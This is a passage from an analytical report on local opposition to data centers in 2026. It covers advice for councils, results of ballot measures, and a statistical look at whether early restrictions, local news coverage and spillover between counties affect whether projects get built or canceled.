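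A council first needs to find out whether a data center is already planned. Cuyahoga County, Ohio, published a guide in May 2026 that lists the signs: a vague description such as "light industrial", a limited liability company as the applicant, a large parcel, high power and water needs, and early contact with an economic development agency. If the council finds such a project, it can ask its lawyer whether the developer has vested rights.

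The council can then work through the gaps that caused trouble elsewhere:

1. Define data centers in the zoning code, so that staff can't treat them as offices or warehouses.
2. Ask the water utility how much it can spare on its busiest day, and set limits on peak use as well as annual use.
3. Measure existing noise near likely sites before choosing a decibel limit and a distance from homes.
4. Decide which projects need a public hearing, and require developers to disclose their power and water needs before it.
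5. Publish the draft and schedule every notice early enough to repeat one if something goes wrong.

Delay can give a town some bargaining power too. Local Progress' *No Buildout for Billionaires*, a guide for local officials who want to restrict data centers, argues that developers depend on speed and pursue several sites at once. A town that delays a project may get better terms, or the developer may go to another town. Losing the project would suit residents who oppose it, but not those who would accept it under stricter conditions for the tax revenue.

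The rules also need to be enforceable after a data center opens. Birmingham requires a noise study once construction is finished, but WBHM found nothing in the ordinance on how the city might monitor water, power or noise in later years. A council could require annual meter readings and noise tests at the owner's expense and, before approving the first site, set the penalty for exceeding a limit.

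## Ballot votes, and how often opposition stops a project

Local voters sided with opponents of data centers on 46 of the 47 related ballot measures decided in 2026 by November 13, according to McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*. Projects are much harder to stop. Of the 898 projects that Miklian could date and place in a county, developers had canceled 11% by October, for any reason, and had started building 43%.

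### Votes before November

Port Washington, Wisconsin, held the first vote of the year in April. Residents voted 2,710 to 1,371 to require the city to get their approval before it creates a tax district that is worth $10 million or more or has project costs above $10 million. The rule covers any kind of development, but Krawczyk described the vote in *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* as a response to unwanted data center construction.

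In June, voters in Monterey Park, a left-leaning city in Los Angeles County, permanently banned data centers by passing Measure NDC, which the city had put on the ballot. According to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, the measure changed the land use element, the part of the city's general plan that sets out where each kind of building can go. Its stated purpose was to "protect air quality, drinking water resources, and public health," Teirstein and Yoder reported. In California, a ban that voters adopt is generally harder to undo than one a council passes, because repealing it usually takes another vote.

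### The 41 measures on November 3

CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states on November 3, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Ballotpedia, a website that tracks elections, also counted 41. The table uses the breakdown from Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026).

| Measure | Number | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
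| Full ban | 5 | California, Florida, Ohio | Approved |
| Partial ban, such as a limit on size | 12 | Kansas, Maine, Ohio | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Approved |
| New zoning rules | 2 | Adams County, Ohio | Approved |
| Voter approval for large projects | 2 | Grove City, Ohio; Janesville, Wisconsin | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers seeking certain tax incentives | 1 | Perry, Ohio | Approved |
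| Advisory statement against data centers | 2 | Illinois | Approved |
| Advisory statement in favor | 7 | Illinois, New Jersey, Ohio | Rejected |
| Rezoning of particular sites | 4 | Wilmington, Ohio | Rejected |
| Permission for data centers in one area | 1 | Boulder City, Nevada | Rejected |
| Terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | Ashville, Ohio | Rejected |
| Extra review of large industrial projects | 1 | Harwood, North Dakota | Rejected |

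The total of 41 overstates the number of separate disputes. The four Wilmington measures all concerned one proposed $6 billion data center. Ohio had 21 of the measures, and Conserve Ohio, a campaign against large data centers, helped many communities there write theirs (Whalen 2026, *Voters across the country reject data centers*). Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury all banned data centers that use more than 25 MW (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Organizers had proposed the same limit statewide.

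Grove City's residents will now vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 MW of power or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Even with full evaporative cooling, a 20 MW data center needs about 240,000 gallons a day, so most projects would reach the power limit first.

### Harwood, and why the counts differ

Residents of Harwood, a town of about 940 people near Fargo, voted 325 to 105 against a measure that would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved any large industrial project. News stories presented Harwood as the only place that voted for data centers, but the measure would not have affected the data center that Applied Digital was already building there, according to Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*. Mayor Blake Hankey said the measure could have hurt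 other businesses and would have been "financially burdensome to a city our size."

The residents who proposed the measure had learned of Applied Digital's project about three weeks before construction began in September 2025. Hankey had signed a nondisclosure agreement with the company that July, according to *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026). The residents blame the measure's defeat on a campaign against it, according to *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (Minot Daily News, 2026). Harwood voters rejected the extra review, which is weak evidence that they wanted more data centers.

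Miklian, a professor at the University of Oslo, counted 42 questions in 39 places across eight states on November 3, and the industry lost all of them. He included only questions specifically about data centers, which probably explains why Harwood, North Dakota, is missing. The measure in Janesville, Wisconsin, may be missing for the same reason, since it covers any development above $450 million on a particular site. Leaving out those two states would reduce CNBC's count from ten states to eight. This is only the most likely explanation, because Miklian doesn't list the states. He must also have found at least three questions that Ballotpedia did not count.

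In a third count, by the polling firm Redbud Consulting, the industry won one of 45 measures, Rogelberg reported. The industry therefore lost at least 97% of the measures in every count.

Of the 42 ballot questions, 29 proposed restrictions, which voters approved. The other 13 were on whether to allow or support development, and seven of those were advisory. The abstract of Miklian's paper inaccurately describes the result as the rejection of 42 data center proposals.

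### Margins in Republican and Democratic places

The side against data centers won between 60.1% and 88.3% of the vote on each of the 42 questions, with a median of 77.2%. Thirty-two of the questions were binding, and the other ten were advisory, so a council could ignore the result.

Miklian matched 38 of the 39 places to their results in the 2024 presidential election. Twenty-nine had voted Republican and nine Democratic, and all 38 opposed data centers. In Granville, Ohio, where Kamala Harris won 64.7% of the two-party vote, 82.4% took the restrictive side. In Trenton, Ohio, where Donald Trump won 77.0%, 79.7% did.

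Trenton's results strongly suggest that most Republicans there opposed data centers, though town-wide totals can't show this directly. If the same people voted in both elections and every Harris voter opposed data centers, at least 74% of Trump voters must have opposed them too. Turnout changed between the elections, so the true figure could be somewhat lower.

### Why places that vote are not typical

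These margins are mostly larger than the 57 to 75% opposition that national pollsters found, partly because ballot questions offer no neutral answer and partly because votes usually take place only where people have already organized. Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that citizens, rather than elected officials, started more than half of the November measures.

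Many attempts to force a vote fail. In Sioux Falls, South Dakota, opponents of a rezoning collected 5,012 signatures in January and needed 6,704, as Heidelberger (2026) reported in *Sioux Falls Data Center Referendum Petition Fails; January Chills Signature Collection*. Ballotpedia lists others:

- In Joplin, Missouri, opponents submitted about 2,800 signatures and needed about 5,000.
- In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land.
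- In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not force a vote on tax incentives for the Nebius data center.
- In Mason, Michigan, residents who thought the city's data center rules were too weak petitioned for a vote, and the council repealed the rules instead.

Only the shortfalls in Sioux Falls and Joplin are any indication of how many people objected, and even there the weather or a short deadline may have mattered more.

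A successful petition doesn't guarantee that most voters agree with it, either. In Clarksville, Arkansas, residents gathered 425 signatures against each of two ordinances that let the city issue bonds for Serverfarm's data center. On December 1, voters upheld the financing, worth up to $55 billion (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). Under the ordinances, the city leases the project to the developer's companies, which make agreed payments instead of paying property tax.

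The Clarksville data center was already under construction, and the vote did not directly decide whether to build it. Voters may have been more willing to finance a project they expected to get anyway. Even so, the people who forced the vote clearly lost.

Two more votes are due in December. On December 8, Hollis, Maine, will decide on a 180-day moratorium. On December 15, Mandan, North Dakota, will decide whether to ban data centers of 25 MW or more. A developer has proposed one there but still needs the city's approval, according to McCauley.

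### Races for office

Data centers were also an issue in state and federal races. Ruddock reported that the governors-elect of Texas, Georgia and Maine had all called for pauses on construction. Democrats won control of Georgia's utility commission for the first time since 1996. Data centers' effect on bills had already become a major issue in the previous year's elections. The change in control could affect household bills more directly than a town's ban can. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called his opponent "the face of data centers" and went on to win a Senate seat.

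None of this shows that data centers decided those races. By November 5, Democrats had gained a net 262 state legislative seats nationwide, so many of these candidates would probably have done well without the issue. Ruddock, a critic of the industry, also cautions that statewide victories rarely depend on one subject. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centers were a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress, but the question didn't separate AI from data centers or supporters from opponents.

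The link between opposition to data centers and election results is easier to see in small towns. In Pine Island, Minnesota, Mark Lang, a pilot who had never run for office, won two-thirds of the vote for mayor against an incumbent who supported a planned Google data center. In Hermantown, two newcomers who opposed another Google project won council seats with more votes than a member who had voted for it, as reported in MPR News' *Data center backlash ousts incumbents in some Minnesota towns* (2026). Lang said many people were angry at being "left out of the loop" rather than really against data centers.

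Hermantown's council approved the project the week before the election, so the new members will take office after the main decision. Pine Island's project was already on hold because a legal settlement requires a more thorough environmental review.

### What trackers count as blocked or delayed

News coverage of stopped projects often relies on trackers such as Data Center Watch, which the AI firm 10a Labs runs. Data Center Watch counted 48 projects worth $156 billion as blocked or delayed in 2025. Teirstein and Yoder gave a figure of at least 75 projects worth roughly $130 billion for the first three months of 2026, but did not name its source.

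If the two counts used similar methods, the monthly number of affected projects rose from four to 25, while their average value fell from about $3.3 billion to $1.7 billion. Some of the rise may reflect more thorough searching. According to the same story, opposition groups were fighting 1,500 planned data centers by June, and 75 projects is only about 5% of that number.

Counting delays makes opponents look more successful than they are. The totals combine projects whose hearings slipped by a month with projects that developers abandoned, and the dollar figures are the amounts companies announced, which may differ from what they would have spent. Saline Township rejected the OpenAI and Oracle campus but settled about five weeks later. Tucson refused to annex Project Blue, but the developer is building it. Delay can still matter, as it did for the Digital Gateway in Virginia.

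Miklian distinguishes delaying a project from stopping it permanently. To show a delay, researchers have to compare the project's timeline with those of similar projects. They can show that opponents stopped a project permanently only by following it long enough to see that the developer doesn't return.

According to a later count in his own inventory, developers had started building 388 of the 898 projects and canceled 95 by October 2026, while 415 were still only announced. Of the projects either started or canceled, about one in five were canceled. Not all 95 cancellations can be attributed to opposition, because projects also fail over financing or grid connections.

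### Where local governments have acted

Miklian compiled a list of 2,191 data center projects from four sources, including federal air permits, and matched it to an inventory of local restrictions adopted since January 2017. By October 2026, local governments had adopted 603 restrictions, 534 of them in 2026. The restrictions were in 445 counties, or about 14% of US counties and county equivalents. But a county counts even if only one of its towns acted, and the inventory's compilers had marked 234 of the records for further checking.

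Of the 445 counties, 256 (58%) had no data center project on record. Their officials may have acted in advance, as Lochbuie did, or may have known of a project the developer had not announced. Still, 27% of counties with a recorded project had a restriction, compared with 10% of those without one.

When a project did come first, local governments usually acted quickly or not at all. Thirty-three counties got their first restriction in the month of the announcement or the next five months, nine in the following six months, and 12 in the year after that. According to the abstract, "successful resisters" were most likely to act in the first six months. The figures cover the timing of restrictions but don't compare the success of early and late ones.

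### Whether early restrictions stop construction

To see whether restrictions work, Miklian looked at 110 projects in counties where a local government adopted one within six months of the announcement. He compared them with the other 788 projects in the sample.

| Projects | Total | Construction started | Canceled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early restriction, with opposition recorded before it | 71 | 17 (24%) | 14 (20%) |
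| Early restriction, with no opposition recorded before it | 39 | 1 (3%) | 10 (26%) |
| All other projects | 788 | 370 (47%) | 71 (9%) |

Overall, construction had started on 16% of the projects with an early restriction and on 47% of the others. Most of that gap comes from the age of the projects. Companies announced 86 of the 110 restricted projects in 2026, so those had at most ten months to break ground, while many of the projects without an early restriction had years. Fewer of the new projects would have started even if no town had restricted them.

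When Miklian compared projects announced in the same month and adjusted for their size, the gap in construction starts shrank from 31 percentage points to 7.9. The 95% interval runs from 16.8 points fewer starts to 2.0 points more, so the data are consistent with either a substantial effect or none. A better test would follow every project for a full year, but only 15 of the projects with early restrictions were old enough for that.

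The method could also hide a real effect, because it matches projects and restrictions by county. A city's moratorium applies only within the city, but the study counts every project in the county as exposed to it. Only 39 of the 175 matches between a project and a restriction involve a rule adopted by the county. Some rules also exempt the project they are matched with, as Independence's pause did for Nebius. Dropping that project widens the gap to 8.8 points, but the interval still includes zero.

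Another problem is that the month construction began is unknown for 15 of the 18 projects that broke ground despite an early restriction. Two of the other three had started before the restriction took effect.

### The counties with no earlier protest

Miklian expected restrictions to work best where residents had already organized, but found the reverse. After the same adjustments, projects under restrictions were only 1.4 percentage points less likely to have started than the 788 others where researchers had recorded earlier opposition, compared with 20.2 points where they had recorded none. The difference is too large to attribute easily to chance, but it depends on a group of just 39 projects.

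Residents tend to organize once a developer files for permits, when a moratorium may come too late to cover the project, as with Nebius in Birmingham. A council that acts before anyone protests may be dealing with a project at an earlier stage, which is easier to stop and more likely to fail on its own. Protests could therefore be associated with fewer stopped projects without being the cause.

The records of opposition are also unreliable. AI models checked a sample of 100 entries from one of the trackers and found source excerpts that fully supported the named group's involvement for only seven entries and partly supported it for ten. Some of the 39 projects may have faced protests that no source recorded.

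### Cancellations that came before the restriction

Developers had canceled 24 of the 110 projects with an early restriction, or 22%, compared with 9% of the others. Of those 24 cancellations, ten came before the restriction, eight came after it, and six came in the same month. This order weakens the evidence that restrictions work, although the newer projects had less time to fail.

A restriction can't have caused a cancellation that came before it, although the threat of a restriction might have. Local officials may also have passed a restriction after a project collapsed, to keep other developers away. In nine cases the cancellation date is the date of a report about it, so the developer may have pulled out earlier. More than ten of the cancellations could therefore have come before the restriction.

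Eight projects, or 7% of those with early restrictions, clearly ended after a local government acted. Including the six cases from the same month raises the share to 13%. Neither figure includes projects that developers may still abandon.

### How restrictions spread between counties

Opposition groups often work in more than one county, and a town can copy its neighbor's ordinance. Miklian's abstract describes a "strong proximity spillover effect," but the paper's results are much less certain.

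The test covered counties connected by a shared opposition group. In the three months after one county adopted a restriction, connected counties that bordered it adopted their first restriction in 5 of 54 monthly observations (9%). Connected counties that did not border it did so in 14 of 202 (7%). Both rates are far above the usual rate of about one in 900 (0.1%). However, restrictions were spreading everywhere in 2026, and groups choose to work where they expect support, so the shared groups may not have caused the higher rates.

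Comparing counties in the same state and month removes part of that problem. The estimated increase is then 5.8 percentage points a month for neighboring counties, with an interval from −1.2 to 12.7. For connected counties farther away, it is 1.4 points, and that interval also includes zero. Miklian calls the test for neighboring counties inconclusive.

Two cases in Iowa show how hard it is to tell whether one local government copied another. Linn County paused new applications in July 2026, and Iowa Public Radio covered the decision. Seven weeks later, the city of Waterloo, in Black Hawk County, adopted its own pause. Waterloo's council may have followed Linn County's example, but its residents also had their own reason to object, because they had learned that the city had offered a developer tax breaks and land for one dollar.

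### The role of local news

Local reporting helps residents find out about a project in time to object. By the month a project first appeared in Miklian's records, journalists had covered it in 60% of counties with at least three local news outlets and in 40% of counties with fewer. Residents had already taken some action in 22 of 95 counties with confirmed coverage and in 9 of 96 without it. Part of that difference may be because researchers learn about protests from the news.

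Earlier coverage did not lead to more restrictions. In the five months after the announcement month, 11 of 82 counties with coverage adopted their first restriction, compared with 10 of 82 without it. The abstract suggests that access to local media triggers "more successful resistance" through moratoria, but these figures don't support that.

News coverage may matter more for who gets to take part. In 15 counties, reporters published the date of a hearing, vote or public meeting, typically 12 days ahead. Residents attended, asked questions or spoke in 11 of those counties.
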